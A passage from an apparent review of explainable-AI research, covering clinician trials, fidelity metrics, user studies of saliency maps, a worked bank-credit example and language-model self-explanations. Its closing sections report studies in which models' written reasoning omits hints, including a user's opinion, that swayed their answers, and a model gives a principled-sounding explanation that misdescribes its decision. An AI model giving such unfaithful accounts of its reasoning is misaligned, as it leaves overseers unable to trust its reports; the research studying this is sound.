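JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* summarises three studies of AI-assisted mushroom hunting, one of them at a science and art festival. Visual explanations led to more appropriate trust in the AI and to more correct decisions. These studies measured what people decided, whereas the Kraków study examined how they interpreted charts.

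### Doctors and clinical decisions

Medical experiments have involved many more experts, but they too have mostly measured the experts' decisions. The subject is pressing because about 66% of physicians used some form of machine learning in late 2024, according to an American Medical Association survey cited in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*.

In a 2023 trial published in the medical journal JAMA, 457 clinicians assessed written patient cases with the help of an AI, and explanations did not protect them against a biased model. The trial recorded their diagnoses but did not test whether they understood the explanations, so it is unclear whether they misread them, ignored them, or read them correctly without realising that the reasons were bad.

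*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested how advice affected the doses that 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed. Each doctor chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. For each patient, they saw either no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggestion, or an AI's suggestion with a simple explanation of which features mattered. The AI's suggestions significantly changed the doses, but adding an explanation did not increase this influence. Doctors who said they found the explanations more useful were also no more likely to be influenced by them.

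This experiment did not test understanding either, and its measure of influence is hard to interpret. A good explanation should make doctors follow good suggestions more and bad ones less. These effects could cancel out, making the explanation appear to have no influence.

A better measure is whether decisions are correct. Explanations improved accuracy in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, but the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, anything that persuades people to accept the advice will raise accuracy, even if they don't understand the reasons for it. If the model makes mistakes, the same persuasion could do harm. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the problem that a convincing explanation can lead people to trust wrong advice.

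*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, sorts them by what they assessed and whether explanations had a positive effect:

| What the studies assessed | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Decision-making | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Actionability | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
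| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Many of the 33 studies asked clinicians to rate how clear an explanation was, which does not test comprehension, so the top row may be less encouraging than it looks. One study that did test comprehension, across six types of output, found that it varied significantly and often differed from what clinicians believed they had understood. In another, radiologists had difficulty interpreting maps of which parts of a prostate scan had influenced the model's output. Only six studies examined safety, the main purpose of human oversight, and their results were mixed.

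*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports that some researchers conclude hospitals should rely on rigorous validation of models instead of explanations. Validation is the better way to check whether a model works for a group of patients, and hospitals should do it whatever explanations they provide. But a validated model still makes mistakes, and a doctor cannot use validation to determine whether the model is wrong about a particular patient. Explanations are supposed to help doctors recognize these mistakes, but in the JAMA trial they did not.

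*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test of whether doctors take in what an explanation contains. Doctors chose insulin doses alone, then with an AI's suggested dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. In ten cases, without the doctors' knowledge, the researchers replaced the real explanation with a faulty one by shuffling the contributions among the features. An expert checked that none of the shuffled explanations described a rare but plausible case.

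If doctors decide as well and feel as confident with shuffled explanations as with the real ones, they are probably not using the reasons given. A bank could run the same test on old applications. For our applicant, it would swap the SHAP values, giving income +2.5 and debt +17.5. An officer who reads the explanation should ask why owing £8,000 would add so much to the score.

### Does understanding have to lead to action?

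Even an officer who reads the correct values perfectly may have no idea what to do next. Many researchers therefore want explanations to be actionable, meaning that people can do something in response to them. Mansi and colleagues listed what their 14 participants wanted to know and what they would do with it. The list contains 12 kinds of information, in four groups:

| Group | Information the participants wanted |
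|---|---|
| The model's output | Which variables affected it; what different inputs would lead to |
| How developers made the system | Technical details and accuracy; developers' assumptions; where the data came from |
| The working environment | Trusted outside sources; the credentials of developers and other users; other users' experiences; who else is involved in the decision |
| Accountability | How to get help or report an error; consequences for the user; consequences for patients, students and families |

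SHAP values and counterfactuals mainly provide the two kinds of information in the first row. The rest would have to come from documentation, other software or colleagues. For example, one doctor wanted to see the price of a drug displayed beside the AI's recommendation, to judge whether the patient could afford the treatment. A teacher who saw an accuracy of 95% asked what happens to the other 5%. The participants did not distinguish between the model, its explanation and the buttons around it, so an expert who calls an explanation unhelpful may be complaining about any of the three.

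The 60 actions fall into three types:

| Type of action | Different actions | Total mentions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting with the AI system | 13 | 200 | Opening a patient's record |
| Acting outside the system | 17 | 270 | Calling a pharmacist |
| Changing one's own thoughts or beliefs | 30 | 2,190 | Thinking of alternative treatments |

More than 80% of the mentions concern mental actions, partly because participants were describing their thoughts about a non-interactive picture of a screen. They were also predicting what they would do, and people may act differently with a real patient waiting.

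Whether understanding an explanation requires action depends on whether mental actions count. Mansi and colleagues include mental actions, such as understanding the model and trusting it more. By this definition, every explanation that someone understands is actionable, so actionability adds nothing to the test of understanding.

A person can understand an explanation without visibly acting on it. For example, an officer may read an explanation, correctly conclude that the model's refusal is justified, and approve the refusal as they would have done without the explanation. A study that recorded only changed decisions would not detect the officer's understanding.

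People can also act without understanding an explanation. To contest a decision, for example, a customer only needs to know where to send a complaint. One of the legal experts interviewed by State and colleagues said of customers who receive a SHAP chart that "they can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".

Action is therefore neither necessary for understanding nor proof of it. Speith and colleagues' account avoids both problems because it is based on what a person is able to do. The officer who approved the refusal could have spotted a bad one, and a researcher can check this by including bad refusals in the test. Before such a test, a bank can still use Mansi and colleagues' list to help find out which abilities its officers need. If they mostly need to advise applicants, the bank should test whether they can name a change that would raise the score to 75.

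### Explanations in the field's own concepts

One remedy is to explain the model in terms that experts already use. Lenders, for instance, often compare an applicant's debt with their income. For our applicant, an officer would grasp "debt is 20% of a year's income" faster than "+17.5 for income and +2.5 for debt".

An explanation that uses the officer's concept may describe something the model does not do. The bank's model has separate features for income and debt, and nobody designed it to compare them. The bank can check this with a second applicant who earns £150,000 and owes £30,000, which is also 20%. If the ratio alone determined the score, both applicants would score 70. If their scores are far apart, the explanation sounds right to a lender but has low fidelity. The same problem could arise with Arya and colleagues' idea of training a model to give reasons in officers' own words,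 because the model could learn which reason officers usually give without using that reason to calculate the score.

Developers can avoid the problem by building the concept into the model. The bank could retrain the model with the ratio as a feature instead of debt, and SHAP values would then describe the effect of the ratio. For mushrooms, developers could train a model to identify the species and then look up whether that species is edible. A mycologist could check the identification and would know from experience which species people confuse.

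Rewording the existing charts could not have achieved this in Kraków, because the model did not include species as a feature. In medicine too, *ContextualSHAP* (2025) found that rewording does little for experts. Laypeople rated SHAP charts as more understandable when a language model added a text explanation, and rated them higher still when the text fitted their context. Doctors saw only a marginal difference between the two kinds of text and preferred short explanations. According to the paper, doctors' expertise let them interpret SHAP output directly. But the study relied on ratings and interviews, and about half of the machine-learning practitioners in Kaur and colleagues' survey described the score on such charts wrongly, which gives reason to doubt that claim.

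There is little direct evidence that experts understand concept-based explanations better. *X-CHAR*, a model that recognises complex human activities, explains its outputs with concepts instead of raw inputs. Its developers compared it with other methods by asking 75 online workers per dataset which of two explanations was easier to understand. This measures the preferences of ordinary users, so it cannot show whether specialists would accept the concepts or notice when the model applied one wrongly.

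### Training experts to read explanations

The alternative is to keep the explanations and teach experts to read them. Simkute (2024) argues for this in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, drawing on literature reviews and a study of scientists who work with AI developers. Because experts often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task, Simkute recommends that organisations first train experts properly, support them when a system is new, and let them keep learning about it from its developers. Explanations should then build on this training and support.

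Training users takes fewer resources than rebuilding a model, and people can learn quickly. After practising with Xuan and colleagues' Explanation Navigator, lay users became much better at recognising what a SHAP chart cannot show. But they took the test straight after practising, so the result does not show what a credit officer would remember six months later.

General lessons in reading charts may not be enough. In the Kraków study, students who were better at reading infographics did not interpret the explanations noticeably better. Simkute also describes a growing gap between newer experts, who know a lot about AI but less about their field, and older experts, who know their field well but less about AI. A single course would suit neither group. A senior credit officer may need to learn what +2.5 means, while a junior one may read the number correctly but need to learn when a score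 of 18 is unreasonable.

Training cannot help experts who understand a chart and reject it for a good reason. A course on SHAP would not, and should not, have persuaded the mycologists that cap diameter and stalk colour can replace the species. A bank should find out why its officers ignore an explanation before it chooses a remedy. It could ask them which features the model relied on for one applicant, and then whether they would rely on the same ones. Officers who get the first answer wrong need training or a clearer chart. If they get it right but object to the features, the bank should tell its data scientists, because the model may be flawed.

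A bank with both problems could test both remedies at once by dividing its officers into four groups that receive the training, the new explanations, both or neither. Under the earlier assumptions for a ten-question test, about 126 officers would be enough to detect an average benefit of one more correct answer from either remedy. The bank would need about four times as many to detect whether training changes the benefit of the new explanations by one correct answer.

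## Why an accurate explanation can fail its reader

Officers can understand an explanation more easily if they are trained or if it uses their own terms, but developers more often work on its fidelity. They compare explanation methods by computed fidelity scores and usually assume that a higher score means a better-informed reader. Researchers first tested this assumption in 2026 by varying fidelity in steps while keeping the rest of the explanation the same.

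### How researchers compute fidelity

A deletion test removes features in the order in which the explanation ranks them, most important first, and records the output after each removal. If the ranking is right, the output drops quickly. The deletion score is the average height of the resulting curve, so lower is better:

deletion score = (1/n) × Σ [s(k−1) + s(k)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to n,

where n is the number of features and s(k) is the output after k removals.

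Our applicant scores 70, and SHAP ranks income (+17.5) above debt (+2.5). Removing a feature means averaging over its values among applicants, as in the SHAP calculation.

| Order of removal | Score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt (SHAP's ranking) | 70 → 45 → 50 | 52.5 |
| Debt, then income | 70 → 60 → 50 | 60 |

SHAP's ranking does better. An insertion test instead starts with no features known and adds them in order of importance, so a higher score is better. SHAP's ranking gives scores of 50, 60 and 70, which average 60, while the opposite ranking averages 52.5.

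These scores depend on what the researcher puts in place of a removed feature. If the researcher replaces a removed debt with zero instead of averaging, the first row becomes 70 → 45 → 70 and its deletion score rises to 57.5, although the model and ranking are the same. With photographs, researchers often paint the removed pixels black. The model may not have been trained on any half-black photographs, so its output can fall just because the picture is unusual. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the model after each removal, but then they are no longer testing the original model.

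Overlap tests compare the explanation with a region that the researcher knows, or assumes, to be the right one. Suppose a bank invents 200-day account histories in which only days 101 to 130 determine the output, and an explanation highlights days 110 to 139. The two regions share 21 days, so 21/30, or 70%, of the highlighted days are correct. A stricter measure, intersection over union, also penalises the true days that the explanation missed:

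IoU = days in both regions / days in either region = 21/39 ≈ 0.54.

The "pointing game" is a cruder version for photographs. It counts an explanation as correct if its most strongly highlighted point lies inside a box a person drew around the object.

Deletion and overlap can disagree because deletion depends on what the model uses, whereas overlap depends on what the researcher thinks it should use. One demonstration model distinguishes huskies from wolves by background features such as snow. An explanation that highlights the snow would score well on deletion, because removing the snow changes the output, but badly on overlap with the animal. Conversely, *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that people who see the object highlighted may wrongly conclude that the model relies on it.

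Even deletion and insertion, which both measure faithfulness, can rank methods differently. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods for producing saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that influenced the output. Guided Backpropagation had the best deletion score (0.069, compared with 0.127 for Grad-CAM; lower is better), but Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.901, compared with 0.850; higher is better). A developer could therefore honestly report either method as more faithful.

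### An experiment that varied only fidelity

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, designed a task in which people could not fall back on common sense. Each trial showed a curve of 200 time points, most of it a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance. At a random place, the researchers added either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) spanning 30 time points. It looked much like the ups and downs around it, so people could hardly pick it out without help. The researchers simulated an AI that always followed this rule, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation was.

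The explanation was a heat map over the curve. For one group, it marked the true region. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the true region. They added the same kind of noise in every group, so the heat maps looked alike. The heat maps showed where the peak or valley was but not which it was, so they did not reveal the answer.

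The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each was in one group. They predicted the AI's output for 20 curves with feedback, then for 20 more without. The heat map was visible throughout.

| Heat map correct | People | Mean accuracy in the test | Standard deviation | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
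| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Guessing would give a mean of .5 and, with 20 questions, a standard deviation of about .11. The two lower groups came close to both figures.

Baer and colleagues ran two tests on each comparison. The first checked whether accuracy fell at all. A non-significant result would not show that accuracy stayed the same, so the second checked whether the data ruled out a fall of 10 percentage points or more, equivalent to two extra mistakes in 20 questions.

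| Change in correctness | Fall in accuracy (points) | Significant fall? | Fall of 10 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 6.6 | No | No |
| 100% to 70% | 14.6 | Yes | No |
| 100% to 55% | 16.5 | Yes | No |
| 85% to 70% | 8.1 | Yes | No |
| 70% to 55% | 1.9 | No | Yes |

The result in the first row is inconclusive. The fall of 6.6 points has a standard error of about 4.2, so it is 1.6 standard errors from zero and 0.8 from ten points, while each test requires a distance of about 1.7. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7, so an explanation that is 85% correct might be nearly as good as a perfect one or a good deal worse. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of .173, but scores in the top group varied much more. If the true fall is 6.6 points, a new study would need about 125 people per group, instead of 51, to have an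 80% chance of detecting it.

Because participants' accuracy stopped falling once the explanations' fidelity dropped below 70%, Baer and colleagues suggest that there is a fidelity threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%. A simpler explanation is that the 70% group was only 4.4 points above chance and had almost no accuracy left to lose. A further fall of ten points would have put it clearly below chance. Accuracy fell by similar amounts between 100% and 85% fidelity and between 85% and 70%, which would also fit a steady decline that ends at chance. The experiment shows that large losses of fidelity harm understanding, but not that people tolerate small ones.

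The results for the perfect heat maps matter most for a bank that already has a faithful explanation. Only 23 of the 51 people who saw them predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs correctly. Someone who guesses has a 0.6% chance of doing that, so these people had learned something. Many of the others stayed near chance. Of the 23, only 12 could state the rule afterwards. Nine described a wrong one, such as a trend in the curve, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have learned to read the heat map without working out what the AI did, or may have found the pattern hard to put into words.

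People's own ratings would have hidden much of this. In the group with perfect heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the group with the worst ones, 37% still agreed, although their predictions were barely better than guesses. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with prediction accuracy when the heat maps were perfect (.28 to .43, depending on the question), but most correlations were close to zero when the maps were imperfect. A reader who gets a poor explanation is therefore unlikely to notice.

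The results may not generalise, because real explanation methods make errors other than a sideways shift and real models rarely follow one simple rule. The study also had no group without heat maps, so it cannot show whether the 70% heat maps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. Its "correctness" is an overlap measure, so the percentages do not translate into deletion scores, and a bank cannot use them to decide how faithful its SHAP values need to be.

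### Comparisons of real explanation methods

Earlier studies took existing explanation methods, calculated their fidelity scores, and checked whether people did better with the higher-scoring ones. The largest, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), recruited 1,150 people online. Participants studied images with a model's outputs, and some also saw saliency maps from one of six methods. They all then predicted the model's outputs for new images, shown without explanations. The researchers divided the accuracy of participants who had studied with maps by the accuracy of those who had not, so a result above 1 means the maps helped.

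The maps helped most with the model that recognised wolves by the background. By the third test, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of its outputs, compared with 62.9% for people who had studied no maps. Some methods also helped with a model that told apart two families of leaves. None helped with a model that confused two species of fox.

Deletion scores did not predict how useful the methods were. In the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best deletion scores. Colin and colleagues suggest that focusing too much on fidelity may even make explanations less useful. But this negative trend is based on only twelve data points, from six methods in two tasks, so it could easily be due to chance.

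Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether a heat map's overlap with the object in a photograph predicts how accurately people judge a model's label. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the model's label for it and the model's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. The correlation between overlap and participants' accuracy was close to zero in most cases and at most 0.22, so overlap accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

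Some participants in that study saw heat maps from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a photograph without using the model. On everyday objects, they were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for people with Grad-CAM maps and 72.4% for people with no map. The comparison suggests that the map's fidelity hardly mattered because participants could look at the photograph and judge the label for themselves. Showing people three similar photographs from the training data raised accuracy to 76.1%.

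Kares and colleagues asked graduates in information technology to look at three of a model's saliency maps for a type of object and estimate how often the model would classify that type correctly. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of seven computed measures, but people who saw Grad-CAM maps gave the best estimates. Their estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. All three groups were about equally satisfied with their explanations.

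The study also offers some support for fidelity scores. In the Guided Backpropagation and LIME groups, people gave better estimates for objects whose maps had better deletion scores. But in the LIME group, higher insertion scores went with worse estimates. Neither result is firm, because every participant saw the same 12 types of object and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between objects. One unusually easy type could therefore have produced a significant result.

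These studies undermine the practice of choosing an explanation method by its fidelity score. In the study by Kares and colleagues, a developer who chose the method with the best deletion score would have chosen the wrong one for the participants. None of the studies shows that fidelity is unimportant, however. Baer and colleagues point out that the methods differed in how they looked as well as in their scores, that the differences in scores were often small, and that people could use what they saw in the images to make up for a poor map.

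### Explanations that are plainly wrong

Large errors in explanations should be easier to detect in people's performance than small differences in fidelity. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify birds, first alone and then with advice from an AI that identified half of the birds correctly. Along with the advice, some participants saw a written description, such as "a yellow belly", and others saw three photographs of similar birds. For half of the birds, the explanation did not fit the species the AI had named, because the description contained a mistake or at least two of the photographs showed other species.

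Wrong explanations reduced accuracy most among the 53 participants who knew less about birds. Their accuracy was 48.8% with correct written descriptions and 42.9% with wrong ones. With photographs, it fell from 49.3% to 36.7%, largely because mismatched photographs made people less likely to follow correct advice.

In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 people classified buildings as Art Deco, Art Nouveau or Georgian. The AI's advice was always correct, and only the explanations varied.

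| Help during the main task | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

The wrong explanations reduced accuracy during the task compared with correct ones (p = .021). According to the abstract, the wrong explanations also left people less able to do the task alone. The evidence for this is weaker, because the difference between 72.5% and 63.3% was not statistically significant (p = .085), and people who had seen wrong explanations did no worse afterwards than people who had seen none.

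Both experiments tested whether an explanation was right about birds or buildings, or fitted the AI's answer, rather than whether it was faithful to the model. For example, the researchers found the bird photographs by searching for the images whose computer-extracted features were most similar. If three different species came up, they counted the explanation as wrong, but it may have fairly represented a model that could not tell those species apart. These studies are good evidence that explanations that contradict the AI's answer can harm people. They provide less evidence about explanations that are coherent but misrepresent the model, which a bank's officers would find much harder to spot.

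### What gets lost between the explanation and the reader

A faithful explanation often leaves out a step that the reader has to supply. The perfect heat maps of Baer and colleagues showed people where to look, but people still had to notice the peak or valley there and connect peaks with Class A. When asked about the rule, 23 of the 200 participants described only the heat map, for example saying that the AI "focused on the hot areas".

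Colin and colleagues think the same gap explains why saliency maps failed with the foxes. A map can show that a model relies on an animal's ears, but not whether it responds to pointed ears or round ones. They found that the maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. A bank's chart has the same problem if it ranks "account history" first but doesn't show the officer what in that history counted against the applicant.

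Some explanations include the information readers need but add too much else. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of an explanation that cites every available feature when most had no effect on the decision. The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes a study of reoffending and income in which the AI's predictions improved people's decisions but LIME explanations did not. It suggests information overload as a reason.

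The direct evidence on overload is mixed. In the apartment-price experiments described earlier, people who saw eight coefficients predicted the model's output less accurately than people who saw none, which supports the idea of overload. For heat maps, Colin and colleagues measured complexity by how far a computer could compress the image. Simpler maps were clearly more useful for the wolves, but not for the leaves. In the study by Kares and colleagues, three of the four significant results on complexity linked more concise maps to worse estimates. A map can be concise because it leaves out something the reader needs.

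Explanations can be difficult to shorten. Suppose a bank wants to tell an officer how debt affects applicants who earn £40,000. These applicants score 76 with no debt, 70 with £8,000 of debt and 18 with £30,000.

| Explanation | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| "Each £1,000 of debt costs about 2 points." | It implies a score of 60 at a debt of £8,000, when the model gives 70. |
| "The first £8,000 costs 6 points, and each further £1,000 costs about 2.4." | It fits this income, but over all incomes the first £8,000 costs 25 points on average. |
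| A table of scores for every income and debt | Nowhere, but the officer has to search it. |

Each added condition makes the explanation more faithful but harder to take in. Colin and colleagues note that a list of all the model's parameters is perfectly faithful but useless to a reader, while a drastic simplification is easy to grasp but may mislead. They expect the most useful explanations to lie between these extremes.

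Whether an inaccuracy in an explanation matters depends on the task. The applicant could safely act on the first sentence in the table. It gives the gain from clearing the debt as 16 points when the real gain is 6, but either is enough for a loan. An officer who used the same sentence to check the model would conclude that this applicant's score was 10 points too high, and might report an error that does not exist.

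Finally, an explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong result. If our applicant has repaid the £8,000 debt but the bank's records still show it, the counterfactual "With no existing debt, your score would have been 76" describes the model correctly. The applicant can see at once that something is wrong, but an officer who has only the file cannot, and the explanation makes the refusal look justified.

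In the study by Morrison and colleagues, photographs that matched the AI's wrong answer made it more convincing to the 42 more expert participants who saw them. When these participants had identified a bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if at least two of the three photographs showed a species other than the one the AI had named. If all three showed the AI's species, they kept it only 29% of the time. The researchers found no such effect among the 41 experts who saw written descriptions.

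Such explanations can also be valuable. People who saw that the wolf model looked at the background learned to predict its mistakes. The same maps would have misled anyone using them to learn about wolves, because they highlighted snow. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues) argues that researchers have never agreed on what saliency maps are for or which of a user's questions they should answer. A bank can at least make the purpose of an explanation clear to its own officers, by telling them that it describes how the model reached a score and is not evidence that the score is right.

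### Fidelity as a minimum requirement

Despite these results, a bank has good reason to consider fidelity, not just which explanation its officers do best with. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, high fidelity did not guarantee understanding, but hardly anyone understood without it. With perfect heat maps, 23 people reached an accuracy of .8. With heat maps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody exceeded .75.

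A second reason is that readers cannot check fidelity for themselves. An officer can tell that a chart is confusing but cannot discover that it is false without access to the model. This matters most for explanations that sound right. In the Austrian credit case, "equal weighting" was easy to understand, and a customer who believed it would have had nothing to contest. User tests may miss such faults, particularly if the false explanation happens to lead to the right answer in the test cases.

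People can benefit from explanations with imperfect fidelity, or with none. Every simplification loses some fidelity, and similar photographs helped people judge labels better than saliency maps did. But those people were judging photographs and did not have to understand the model. An officer who oversees a credit model does have to understand it, so an explanation unrelated to the model can help only by accident.

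Fidelity is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement, and it should apply to the statements the reader will rely on. An average deletion score over thousands of applicants is little help here, because it can hide a group for whom the explanations are wrong. Many statements are easy to test one at a time. The bank can check "With no existing debt, your score would have been 76" by running the model once. It can check "Each £1,000 of debt costs about 2 points" by running the model at several debts, and would find that the statement is wrong at £8,000. Only explanations that pass need testing with officers, which costs far more.

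### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist, argued in 2019 that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining models that nobody can read.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot have perfect fidelity, because if it matched the original model in every case, it would itself be a readable model and a bank would not need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, one applicant in ten gets an explanation for a decision the model did not make, and nobody who sees only the explanation can tell which applicants these are. Rudin therefore holds that a model people can understand only through such explanations does not deserve trust in matters like credit or criminal justice.

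This part of the argument applies best to explanations that imitate the whole model, such as a small decision tree fitted to a large model. It applies less well to a counterfactual, which is a single claim about one applicant and can be exactly true.

Rudin argues that for data in tables, with meaningful features, the difference in accuracy between readable and unreadable models is often negligible once developers have prepared the data well. This challenges the usual defence of unreadable models, which is that they are more accurate. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a small difference, since many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. In the consumer-loan study by Schwartz, Wang and Fang, for example, readable models with ten features performed about as well as XGBoost with all of them.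 The argument is less persuasive for photographs, where a single pixel means nothing and a readable model is much harder to build. Rudin also concedes that readable models take more effort and expertise to develop, and notes that companies can profit from keeping a model secret.

A bank should try a readable model first and keep the complex one only if its extra accuracy is worth the trouble of explaining it. Regulators could reasonably ask to see that comparison.

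But a readable model solves only the problem of fidelity. Its explanation is complete and correct, but so were the perfect heat maps, and more than half of the people who saw those failed to reach an accuracy of .8. Practitioners in the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues did little better than guessing even with charts of a readable model. A readable model can also be wrong about the world. If the bank's records still show the repaid debt, a logistic regression will count it too, although an officer who can follow the calculation is more likely to find the source of the error.

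## Explanations written and read by language models

A readable credit model can be faithful and still hard to understand, while text from a language model tends to be easy to understand but unfaithful. Almost anyone can follow "The bank refused because your debt is high for your income", but the sentence would be just as easy to follow if the credit model had ignored debt. An officer who struggles with a SHAP chart may notice the difficulty and ask for help, but fluent text can sound plausible and misdescribe the credit model without the reader noticing.

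How a bank can check a text depends on where it comes from:

| Text | How it comes about | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | A language model decides, then gives its reasons | Change the application and see whether the model behaves as its reasons imply |
| Written reasoning | A language model works through the case in writing before it decides | Add something that sways the decision and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
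| Attribution in words | Another model decides, SHAP calculates the contributions, and a language model describes them | Compare the words with the numbers, and the numbers with the model |

Attributions in words suit the credit models that banks reported using in 2025. The other two would matter to a bank testing a language model as a lending assistant.

### Inferring what the model would do

GPT-4, an OpenAI model, once said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork. Anyone who believed this would expect the model to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, use this case to introduce counterfactual simulatability, which is how well readers can infer from an explanation what the model would do with related inputs. They score it in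 two ways:

precision = share of the reader's inferences that match the model's output

generality = 1 − average similarity between the inputs about which the reader can infer something

Suppose a lending assistant refuses our applicant, who earns £40,000 and owes £8,000, and explains, "Anyone who owes more than £5,000 is too great a risk." A researcher then tries five other applications:

| Income | Debt | Reader infers | Assistant decides |
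|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | £6,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| £40,000 | £30,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| £60,000 | £12,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| £90,000 | £8,000 | Refuse | Lend |
| £40,000 | None | Cannot tell | Not counted |

Three of the four inferences are right, so precision is 75%. One way to measure the similarity of two applications is to divide the number of values they share by the number of distinct values they contain between them. The first two applications share one value out of three, and the other five pairs share none. The average similarity across the six pairs is therefore 1/18, and generality is about 0.94. If the assistant had said "At an income of £40,000, anyone who owes more than £5,000 is too great a risk", only the first two applications would count. Precision would rise to 100% and generality would fall to 0.67.

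When people made the inferences for a set of yes-or-no questions, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77–84%. Whether the models wrote the explanation before or after the answer made no clear difference. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.012), although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise. That is likely, but 0.012 is probably an underestimate because each precision score was rough. They tried ten related questions per explanation, and readers could infer an answer to only about six of them.

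*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the method to open-ended tasks such as writing. Readers infer a range of possible outputs, and the test is whether the actual output falls within that range.

### Whether self-explanations help

A precision of 80% does not show that an explanation helped, because readers might have guessed as well without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

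gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations of 18 language models help readers predict the models' decisions. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Five language models, including some of the 18, acted as readers. Every model's explanations helped. They reduced wrong predictions by 11–37%, which raised accuracy by about 4–11 percentage points.

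They then replaced each explanation with one from a model of another company or family that had given the same answer. These other models had no access to how the first model had reached its answer, but their explanations still produced 88–95% of the gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. The difference was consistent across five families, which is reasonable evidence that a model's explanation of its own answer contains some information about that model that other models can't provide. But most of the gain came from information about the case that any capable model would have given.

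In 5–15% of cases, all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It chose to drive on. Its explanation was that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The explanation was clear and sounded principled, and only the second case showed that it was wrong.

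People seem to benefit less than these machine readers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Seeing the questions a second time may explain some of that rise, but it is consistent with fluent text persuading people more than it informs them.

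On the same kind of test, explanations raised the accuracy of strong language models by about 15 points and that of weaker ones by about 31. Some of this gain may come from the scoring, because the models could apparently decline to guess, which lowered their accuracy without explanations. Even so, a bank that tested self-explanations only on language models could greatly overestimate how much they help its officers.

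### What written reasoning leaves out

Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can omit something that changed the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model decided. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. One kind of hint was the user's own opinion of the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning.

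On average, the models' reasoning acknowledged what had swayed their answers in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In earlier research that Young cites, the figures were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When the user's opinion had swayed the answer, the models in Young's study acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. If an officer's note saying "I'd refuse this one" swayed a lending assistant, its reasoning might well not mention the note.

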